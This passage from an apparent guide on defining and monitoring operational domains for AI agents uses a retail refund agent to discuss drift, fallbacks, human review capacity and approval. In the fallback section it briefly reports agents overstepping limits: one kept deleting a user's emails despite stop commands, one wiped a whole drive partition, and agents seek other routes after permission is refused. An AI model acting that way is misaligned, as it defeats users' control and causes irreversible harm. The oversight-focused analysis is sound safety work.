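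Waiting for a full batch also delays detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects monitoring to change-point detection, a branch of statistics whose methods are designed to minimize delay for a given rate of false alarms. In one classical version, the software keeps a running score that never falls below zero. Each gift-card request adds ln(4/1), or 1.39, and every other request subtracts ln(99/96), or 0.03. The score tends to fall when gift-card requests hold steady at 1% of all requests and rise when they make up 4%, so the alarm can sound as soon as the score passes a threshold.

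Monitoring harm directly is slower because someone has to judge whether the agent's answers were right. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that supplements a small number of human labels with another model's judgements. In a simulation with a small question-answering model, harder questions began at step 200. The true risk exceeded the permitted level at step 280, but the method didn't raise an alarm until about step 500, and a comparison method took until about step 530. The retailer could use a change in requests as an early warning and then have staff check a sample of the affected cases.

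### Drift within a conversation

An agent's behaviour can also change during one long conversation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a contract that states what must be true before the agent starts, what must stay true while it runs, which actions it may take and how it should recover from a breach. A single breach of a hard rule, such as a spending limit, breaks the contract. The agent may break a soft rule, such as one about tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps.

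Bhardwaj defines drift at step t as a weighted sum:

D(t) = w_c · D_compliance(t) + w_d · D_distributional(t)

D_compliance is the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking. D_distributional is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance above) between the agent's recent actions and those in a reference session where it behaved correctly. A follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), gives default weights of 0.6 for compliance and 0.4 for divergence. If an agent breaks 2 of 12 equally weighted rules and the divergence is 0.10, its drift is 0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.14. The distributional term is meant to give an earlier warning than the compliance term, which responds only after a rule is broken.

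The experiments used a financial adviser with 12 rules. In six-turn conversations with seven models, average drift ranged from 0.073 to 0.154. In 12-turn conversations with four models, it ranged from 0.069 to 0.198, and the highest value was 0.264. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth.

Bhardwaj concludes that contracts keep drift bounded, but the evidence is weak. Agents without a contract received no drift score, so the results have no baseline, and drift was still rising towards the end of the longer conversations. The paper's theorem gives a bound, but it assumes that enforcement pulls the agent back with a force proportional to its drift.

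Agents with a contract broke 5.2 to 6.8 soft rules per conversation, while agents without one broke at most 0.3. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise remain invisible, but the same evaluator also examined the conversations without contracts and found hardly any violations. The contract may have caused some of the extra violations, or the measurement may have treated the two groups differently. Removing every rule from the contract also left GPT-5.2's average drift unchanged at 0.084, although by definition the compliance term should then have fallen to zero.

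The retailer would need to adapt the drift score before using it. Bhardwaj warns that it is unreliable for agents with few kinds of action, and the refund agent has only two tools. If one rare action rose from 1% to 4% of all actions, the distributional term would add only about 0.003 to the score. The reference session can also become outdated as tasks change over weeks or months, causing false alarms.

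In the follow-up paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents in which the first handed its work to the second. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap. The retailer should therefore avoid using the agent's own model to label its conversations for drift.

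### The domain a model can actually handle

All these measurements use categories that people chose, such as gift-card orders or product safety. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that a learned model does not divide the world this way. Engineers can describe the conditions for a physical part, build the part to withstand them and use a simple sensor to detect when those conditions no longer hold. A human operator understands the conditions much as the designers do. But a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the cases it handles poorly need not be the ones people find difficult.

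They illustrate this with an image-recognition model that mistook street art on a building for a bus. A more serious example is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Adding detail to the written domain or testing more unusual cases may close some gaps, but Ryan and McDermid argue that this leaves the underlying mismatch in place and can give engineers false confidence.

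Ryan and McDermid propose using the written domain to design the model, then probing the model to find the domain it can actually handle. Engineers would look for ways to make each gap safe in the wider system, and would retrain the model only if a gap was serious and they had no better remedy. They would also monitor for the conditions in which the model performs poorly, which may not include fog or rain. This would require translating the model's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and each retraining could change the result. Ryan and McDermid say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be", and their short paper reports no experiment.

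For a language agent, the mismatch may appear between two sentences that mean the same thing. One customer writes, "My kettle arrived cracked and I would like a refund." Another writes, "kettle bust when it came, want my money back". Staff would classify both as refunds for damaged items, but the agent might pay one customer and refuse the other.

*AgentDiff* (2026) provides a way to look for such differences by defining an inconsistency rate, the share of questions for which an agent's final answer changes when someone alters the wording or presentation. Paraphrases and synonyms changed agents' answers more often than reordering, reformatting or added distractions did. This supports Ryan and McDermid's concern, but it doesn't show where a model's actual domain ends.

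The retailer could take 300 permitted requests, reword each in five ways and have staff confirm that the meaning is the same. It would then run them on a copy of the agent that cannot move money. It should also repeat the original wording, because an agent may act differently on identical requests. If the action changes in 2% of repeats and 9% of rewordings, the wording accounts for about 7 percentage points. If the agent does badly on messages that never use the word "refund", the retailer could add a menu where customers choose what they want. Ryan and McDermid recommend such remedies in the wider system.

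The written domain is still necessary because it sets the limits of the agent's authority. They object to the assumption that the agent works equally well everywhere within those limits.

### Building a domain from recorded data

Instead of starting with human categories, engineers can try to derive the domain from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. It requires records of conditions inside the domain, with each condition described by continuous numbers such as speed and altitude. Engineers can also supply examples that they know to be outside. The method has five steps:

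1. The software sets aside some of the inside records for calibration and merges near-duplicates among the rest.
2. It places a kernel, a bell-shaped function, on each remaining record. The kernel equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It is wide where records are close together and narrow where they are isolated.
3. For a new condition x, it combines the kernel values α₁(x) to α_N(x) into one score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)). If two kernels give 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give 0, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7.
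4. If a known outside example scores too high, the software shrinks the kernels that contribute most until it no longer does.
5. It uses the calibration records to set a threshold that excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The aircraft data had 622,110 vertical and 385,925 horizontal records. Because the true domain was known, they could check the results on a million new conditions for each part. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true domain. Accepting every condition would have been correct 79% of the time for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part.

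The method also rejected many valid conditions. Its threshold was meant to exclude at most 10% of them, but it accepted only 59% of the true vertical domain and 46% of the horizontal one. The 10% limit applies only to conditions that resemble the records, and the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

In a separate test, the researchers removed one region from the vertical domain. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the conditions in that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given examples from the region labeled as outside the domain.

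Christensen and colleagues caution that the result shows where data are plentiful rather than where operation is safe, so the domain includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and excludes safe ones that never occurred. They have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change after development.

The calculation could run on text if a small language model first converted the messages to numbers, as in the gate by Xu and colleagues. But a refund request for a kettle bought from this shop would lie close to one for the same kettle bought from another shop, though only the first is in-domain. Sparse data in many dimensions are another difficulty. In an artificial test with five dimensions, the default kernel width and a fixed threshold produced a domain that hardly overlapped the true one (at most 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1). Other widths raised the overlap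 to as much as 0.591. Xu and colleagues' gate uses 384 dimensions, none of which has a unit like metres or knots.

The method works better for the numerical parts of the refund agent's domain. The retailer could apply it to the order age, refund amount and number of messages in its test cases. Each limit might look well tested by itself even if the tests include no £480 refund on a 28-day-old order after 18 messages. A low score would reveal this gap, and the retailer could then add tests for such cases or send them to staff.

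## What the agent does when it leaves the domain

Sending a case to staff does not by itself make it safe. Under the risk formula, detection reduces risk only if harm is less likely after a fallback (r_fb) than if the agent carries on (r_out). Suppose the refund agent causes harm in 1% of the out-of-domain requests it handles, but 2% of its fallbacks end in harm because customers wait days for a reply or a payment stops halfway. Out of 2,000 out-of-domain requests, about 26 end in harm if the monitor detects 30% of them and about 38 if it detects 90%, so better detection makes this agent more dangerous.

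### A fallback that injured someone

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what followed. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

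The car's fallback was to pull over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between leaving the traffic lane and staying put based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. Cruise later added that a mapping error had contributed, because the system did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the car would stay where it was in the same situation.

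Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition is only a stable stop and is not guaranteed to carry the lowest risk. He argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. He also suggests that public anger about stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly.

Software has to diagnose what went wrong before it can choose a fallback, and its diagnosis is least reliable just after something unexpected has happened. When the cause is unclear, it should default to the fallback that would do the least harm if the diagnosis were wrong. For example, a car that has just hit someone should stay still. A refund agent that is unsure what went wrong should usually make no further changes until a program has checked which ones have already gone through.

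### Six fallbacks, from a question to a handover

Asking the customer a question disrupts her least. It works when the request would be in-domain if the agent knew one more fact, such as which of two lamps she means. It doesn't help when the agent lacks authority, because no answer from the customer will bring product advice into the domain. She may also close the chat without replying, so the agent should ask before it starts a payment, and the retailer should set a time after which the request expires.

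If only part of a message is out-of-domain, the agent can decline that part and do the rest, provided the parts are independent, which they often aren't. The customer whose kettle smells of burning wants a refund and asks whether she can keep using it. If the agent declines the question and follows the usual refund procedure, it may tell her to post a kettle that could catch fire. A fixed message from the retailer's safety staff, telling her to unplug it and wait for a reply, would be safer than the agent's own advice or silence.

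Dropping to read-only access makes sense when there is doubt about the agent or its surroundings, for example when the payment service keeps timing out or the model version doesn't match the approval. The agent can still tell customers where their orders are. The retailer has to enforce the restriction by withdrawing the refund tool, because an instruction to stop may have no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents, including one in which an agent began deleting a user's Gmail messages in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Blocking one tool may not be enough either, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user refuses permission. Read-only access also cannot recall a payment request already sent, and the agent may keep promising refunds it can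 no longer pay.

Pausing with the state saved suits cases where a person must make one decision and the agent can do the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this pattern on several agent platforms, where the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. In one of Amazon's versions, the person can also change the details of the action before it runs. The saved state can become outdated during the pause. If the agent prepares a refund on Friday and staff approve it on Monday, the order may have passed its 30th day, or a colleague may have refunded the customer by phone. The checker should run every rule again before the payment.

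Undoing completed steps is appropriate when the agent can't finish the task and leaving it half-finished would do harm. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but fails to get a car. It then needs a compensating action for each completed step, such as cancelling the flight. Some steps have no compensating action. In another incident described by Wang and colleagues, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

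Before launch, the retailer can sort its agent's actions by how far software can compensate for them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes three classes (fully, partly and not compensable) and requires explicit authorisation for the last. A refund is partly compensable, because the retailer can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it. A message to a customer is not compensable. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

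Handing over to a person is the most disruptive fallback, because the customer has to wait while a member of staff learns the case. A legal claim requires a handover because the agent has no authority to settle it, and asking a question or pausing would not change that. The handover fails if no staff are free or if the staff member receives a misleading account of what has happened.

### An exit halfway through a refund

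Suppose the refund tool makes two changes. It refunds the customer through the payment service, then marks the item in the stock record as returned and ready for resale. A customer has sent back a £300 coffee machine, the warehouse has scanned it, and the agent calls the tool. The payment goes through, but the stock system doesn't respond. The customer then writes that the machine scalded her hand and that she is going to sue. The conversation has now left the domain, with the refund paid but the stock record not updated.

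| Next step | Payment | Stock record | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Paid | Machine still with the customer | Staff chase her for a machine she has returned |
| Finish as usual | Paid | Ready for resale | The retailer sells a dangerous machine and loses the evidence |
| Reverse the refund | Taken back | Machine still with the customer | She loses money she was owed, and the stock record is still wrong |
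| Mark the machine as returned but not for sale, then hand over | Paid | Returned and held | Staff must still deal with the claim |

Stopping here leaves two records that contradict each other. The fourth option is best because it makes the records agree with each other and with the facts, although it doesn't restore the situation before the refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that compensation can repair a state without erasing what happened.

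Placing a hold on the machine is an action that the domain as written does not permit. The retailer therefore has to approve the agent's fallback actions along with its ordinary ones. Otherwise the agent will have to choose between making an unauthorised repair and leaving the record inconsistent. The agent should also say nothing about who was to blame. It can send the customer a fixed reply confirming that her refund has gone through and naming the department that will contact her about the injury.

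Ordinary code should carry out the repair. Perera and colleagues built a system that logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries the call, then looks for an alternative tool. If both fail, it works backwards through the log, running the compensating action for each step. They report that on complex problems, methods in which a language model plans the recovery used between 1.5 and 8 times as much time and computing as their system.

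Two of its defaults would be dangerous for a retailer. If the system finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it would handle a paid refund as if there were nothing to undo. It also uses a language model to suggest the alternative tool, and that tool might pay the customer by a route the domain excludes. The retailer should write the compensating actions itself and switch off the search for alternatives to payment tools.

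A timeout at the payment service would be worse than one at the stock system, because the agent would not know whether the customer had received her money. If it tries again, it may pay her twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this situation by letting an action succeed and then dropping the confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault, but on the tasks they could do, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. When they simply retried, 53% of the trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. The main study used two small, old Llama models, but newer commercial models were also worse at recovering from a fault than at doing the task.

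The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three UndoBench tasks whose services supported such keys, recovery was perfect, with no duplicates. On five others, whose services ignored the keys, every retry produced a duplicate. The retailer therefore has to find out whether its payment service honours the key and for how long.

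Zhu and colleagues warn that a service may correctly report no payment while an earlier request is still on its way, so checking once can't rule out the payment. A cautious program would wait for the longest delay the service allows, check again, and retry only with the same key and only while that key is valid. If the result is still unclear, the program would pass the case to staff. Meanwhile, the checker should count the uncertain £300 as paid, so that its own rules block a second refund.

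Such fixed rules may be good enough. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of 37 cases, three simpler policies confirmed safe completion in 28, the same number as a planner that searched several steps ahead. The policies and the planner all had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which a retailer would not have.

### Many exits at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in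 smaller outages.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Some of the cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that remote staff will find it hard to help if they treat each car as independent, because they may need to free one car before another can move.

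Cruise's car should have waited for help, while Waymo's cars waited too long because many others needed help at the same time. A fallback that is safe when one agent needs help can become unsafe when a thousand need it at once, so its design has to account for how many people are available to help.

For the refund agent, the number of cases that reach staff each day is

N·[q·d + (1 − q)·f]

where N is the number of requests, q the out-of-domain share, d the detection rate and f the false-block rate. The table assumes 10,000 requests a day, 90% detection, 1% false blocks and six minutes per case.

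| | 2% out-of-domain | 10% out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Detected out-of-domain requests | 180 | 900 |
| In-domain requests blocked by mistake | 98 | 90 |
| Cases for staff | 278 | 990 |
| Hours of work | 28 | 99 |

Four people who each spend seven hours a day on cases can just handle the workload in the first column. The workload in the second column requires fifteen people, and the retailer may have no warning that it needs them.

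Daily totals also don't show surges like those that stopped Waymo's cars. A team of four clears 40 cases an hour. If the news reports a hairdryer fire and 500 customers ask within an hour whether theirs is safe, 450 cases reach staff. Clearing them takes more than 11 hours even if nobody else writes in, and some of those customers will use their hairdryers before they get an answer.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that fewer need to request help, and by adding a system for prioritizing problems. The retailer could have one employee decide what to tell hairdryer owners and send that answer to all 450. It could also put possible injuries ahead of late parcels in the queue. If the queue still grows beyond a set length, the agent should tell customers how long they will wait and give them a phone number for emergencies. During the blackout, Waymo eventually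 suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

Overloaded staff may also make worse decisions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional case, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 cases, sending every action to the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 72% of actions let through 22%. These results follow from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people. If the same rate applied to the retailer's four staff, who handle about 70 cases each, they would be about 60% reliable by their last case of the day.

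### How well people take over

Even a reviewer who has enough time may miss an agent's mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

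In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, such as running the supplied example again. But only 35 tasks included a targeted check whose results could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant did not recognise it. A reviewer of refund cases could make the same mistake by confirming that the amount matches the order without asking whether the customer wanted a refund.

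Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. Still, the staffing calculation is based on six minutes per case, and at 10.8 minutes the 278 cases would take 50 hours. Refund cases are not programming tasks, so the retailer should time its own staff on cases they got right.

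A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

People also approve actions that go beyond the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of them unrequested, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Both groups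 felt well in control. No real money was at stake, which may have made participants more willing to approve actions than a retailer's staff would be.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the agent no longer needs review.

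The account that comes with a case can mislead too. After the Cruise crash, the remote staff seem to have known almost at once that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But the company's response team first rated the crash as minor, and according to Koopman the team didn't receive a clear message about the dragging until more than six hours later. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found a similar loss of information between AI agents. When a plan or deadline came before a firm instruction to stop, an automated auditor judged that 28.3% of 120 handovers had lost information about the restriction. None did when the instruction went directly to the agent that had to obey it.

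*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found that giving the next agent a structured record improved its reporting of completed actions by 10 percentage points, but made almost no difference to whether it performed the right number of updates. The retailer's record for the coffee machine should come from the tool log, not the agent's summary. It should include the payment reference for the £300 already sent and state that the machine is on hold and may not be released without the legal team's approval. It should also include the customer's message in her own words and everything the agent has told her.

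The retailer can measure its reviewers the same way it measures its monitor. If it slips 100 prepared cases with known errors into the queue over a month and staff catch 60, their miss rate is about 40%, and r_fb has to include the harm from the errors they miss.

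## Using the domain in the decision to approve an agent

Nobody should approve an agent until its operational design domain is written down and someone has measured the risk inside it. The retailer can use an approval form on which every field is required: the domain, the estimated risk inside it, how often requests leave it, how many of those requests the monitor misses, the fallback, the owner, and the changes that void the approval. If the miss rate is blank, the approver doesn't sign, because she can't calculate the total from the risk formula without it. If the domain is blank, she would have to weigh every conceivable use of the agent, which Khlaaf called intractable.

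### An approval statement for the refund agent

With invented figures, the head of customer service might sign this:

> I approve the refund agent, running on model release 4.1 and prompt 12, until 30 June 2027. The approval covers only the tasks, customers, tools and limits in its domain table. Harm means a wrong payment, a wrong refusal, or advice that could hurt someone who follows it. The agent caused no harm in 30,000 new in-domain test requests, so I take its rate of harm there to be below 1 in 10,000. About 2% of messages fall outside the domain. The monitor misses 10% of these overall and 40% of those that resemble permitted requests, and it stops 1% of permitted requests by mistake. Counting misses and handovers, the estimated risk is 2.2 harmful outcomes per 10,000 requests, and I accept up to 3. When the agent leaves its domain, it makes no further payments, saves a record and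 passes the case to the returns team, which has four people for about 280 cases a day. The returns manager owns the agent and can switch it off at any time. This approval lapses if anyone changes the model, the prompt, a tool, the group of users or a data source, if more than 3% of a week's messages fall outside the domain, or if the agent's advice injures anyone.

Two figures behind the total need their own evidence. Staff found 60 out-of-domain requests that the monitor had missed and replayed them without harm, which supports a rate below 5 in 100. They also followed up 3,000 handovers and found no harm, which supports a rate below 1 in 1,000. The risk formula then gives

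0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.000216

Almost half of this comes from the requests the monitor misses. The trigger is set at 3% because, by the same calculation, the risk would reach the accepted limit of 3 in 10,000 if about 3.4% of messages fell outside the domain.

The total is less certain than it looks. It combines three upper bounds, each with 95% confidence, so the retailer can have only 85% confidence that all three hold. For 95% confidence in all three, it would need to use about 4.1/n instead of 3/n, which means 41,000 clean in-domain tests to get the same bound. The sum also treats the 2% and the 10% as exact, though both come from samples.

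Anyone can check this statement against later records. If an auditor found five harmful outcomes in 10,000 in-domain requests, she would have good reason to reject the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, which would produce five or more in only about one of every 270 such audits. No audit could disprove a statement that the agent is "reliable enough for customer service", because it doesn't specify a rate.

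### How much risk to tolerate

The domain makes the claim testable, but does not settle whether 3 harmful outcomes in 10,000 requests is acceptable. At 10,000 requests a day, that limit allows about 1,100 harmful outcomes a year. If each were a wrong refund of £50, the retailer would lose £55,000 a year and might accept that loss in return for the service. If one in a hundred were a burn from a faulty kettle, 11 people would be hurt each year, and the head of customer service should refuse to approve the agent.

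She would do better to set separate limits for money and for injury. Tests can support the limit for money but hardly the one for injury, because supporting a claim of fewer than one injury in a million requests would take 3 million trials without an injury. For injuries, she has to rely on removing the hazard, for instance by keeping product advice out of the domain and sending a fixed safety message, and on how well the monitor catches safety questions.

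IMDA asks organisations to decide whether the risk that remains is tolerable, but gives no threshold. That is sensible, since a threshold suited to refunds would not suit payroll or medicine. Utah goes a little further. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for a company that wants to try an AI product under supervision. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office requires more evidence before it allows a test in which mistakes could be serious or hard to reverse. Companies may propose their own safety benchmarks, but the office and the regulator for the field must approve them. A retailer could copy this by having someone outside the team that built the refund agent set the threshold, preferably before the test results come in.

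### Changes that reopen the approval

A change should reopen the approval if it could make one of the numbers in the statement wrong, or let the agent do something the approver has not considered.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Before the agent runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Every measured rate, including the monitor's if it uses the same model | Repeat the tests on new requests |
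| New tool, or a higher limit on an old one | The exact rules and the largest possible loss | Write new rules, then test the tool with the existing ones |
| New group of users, such as trade customers | The mix of requests and the table of who may do what | Sample their messages and test that group separately |
| New data source, such as suppliers' manuals | The accuracy of answers, and protection against instructions hidden in text | Test answers that depend on the source, including with planted instructions |

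Each of these ends with a new signature. When an existing source changes, the owner should at least review the order row and the tests that depend on it again. For example, if a new returns policy shortens the returns period, some of the old test cases will have wrong answers.

The owner should be able to narrow the domain or switch the agent off immediately, without asking anyone, but widening the domain needs the approver's agreement. If the owner narrowed the domain by cutting the refund limit from £500 to £200, more cases would go to a returns team that is already at capacity, so the owner would have to check the staffing the same day.

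Somebody also has to notice the change. At PwC Singapore, according to IMDA, the team that built an agent for drafting reports watches for model changes and manages updates centrally, so that users don't have to. A separate use case owner remains accountable for responsible use of the agent. The retailer needs the same two roles, because the returns manager who owns the refund agent probably won't read the model supplier's release notes.

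### Widening in stages

The retailer cannot follow up 3,000 handovers before the agent has handled any customers. It can get that evidence by supervising the agent closely at first and relaxing the supervision as results come in.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that Utah had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The state's office limits the AI to a narrow domain of adults with acne up to a set severity and low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system must block or escalate cases where the patient is pregnant, breastfeeding or has a known reason not to take the drug. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the AI can only select from preapproved treatment pathways.

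Some of these limits can be enforced more reliably than others. Software can check a drug against a list exactly, but it can account for a pregnancy only if the patient mentions it. The AI assesses the severity of the acne partly from a scan of the patient's face. If it classifies a severe case as mild, that one error may lead it to accept a patient it should have turned away and then choose the wrong treatment.

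Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out Nolla's account of the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
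3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or an escalation.

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology lists daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last, while the state's own page and Nolla both list weekly reviews and monthly samples.

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the state's page, the system must also not have missed any of its hard stops, the rules that force it to block or escalate a patient. Nolla cannot advance if it misses a benchmark, however much time has passed. After a severe adverse event, every prescription goes back to physician review.

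The agreement target is a fairly good filter. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach 95% in a run of 100 prescriptions only about 6% of the time. But the physicians review prescriptions the AI has already written, so they may agree more often than if they had chosen the treatments themselves. Their agreement also doesn't guarantee that a treatment works.

The absence of serious harm is weaker evidence. By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without a serious event are consistent with a rate of up to 6 in 1,000, and a drug regime that seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 would cause no serious event in 500 patients about 61% of the time. The restriction to mild acne and low-risk drugs therefore justifies the pilot better than the early results can. Sampling can also miss errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all the wrong ones in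 37% of months.

Nolla's stages relax the supervision while the list of drugs and eligible patients stays the same. An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how to control a domain with several parts. Its agreement originally let the whole pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Under the revised agreement, each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. Under the original terms, the whole pilot could have advanced after 240 renewals of one common drug and 10 of all the others combined. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

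Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, though the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Utah has started an independent review.

At first, staff could approve every refund the refund agent proposes. The agent could then pay up to £50 by itself, with staff checking each payment the next day, and later up to £500, with staff checking only a sample. The retailer should decide on each of these steps separately for English and Polish, based on the agent's record in that language. It should avoid raising the limit and adding a language in the same week, because if complaints then rose, it would not know which change to reverse.

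An approver can accept only the risks she has authority over. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah's office replies that its agreements apply only to state law and leave the federal regulator's powers intact, which does not settle whether Nolla needs another approval. Similarly, if the refund agent starts to process personal data in a way that only the company's data protection officer may permit, the head of customer service cannot accept that risk.

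### The counterpart in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, uses three concepts that resemble parts of a domain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text.

The *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". This is close to a domain, but it is spread across the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's sales materials and statements. If the retailer wrote a careful domain table and then advertised an assistant that "answers any question about your order", the advertisement would also count towards the intended purpose. So an approver should read the marketing text before signing.

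*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. It can be innocent, as when a customer asks the refund agent about a scorched kettle. Another example is a customer's AI assistant sending the agent forty refund requests in a minute. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of both intended use and such misuse.

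A *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. Because planned changes are exempt, a provider can describe in advance how it will widen the domain in stages and have the stages assessed together. This is also useful for private approvals. For example, the head of customer service could approve the move from £50 to £500 now, provided the agent first meets a stated target.

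The Act's test is looser than the triggers in the approval statement. It may be unclear whether a supplier's unplanned model update affects compliance until someone tests it, and a provider who expects no effect may never test it. Under the retailer's rule, any new model version reopens the approval, so no one has to judge beforehand whether it affects compliance.

These duties have not yet started for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October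 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

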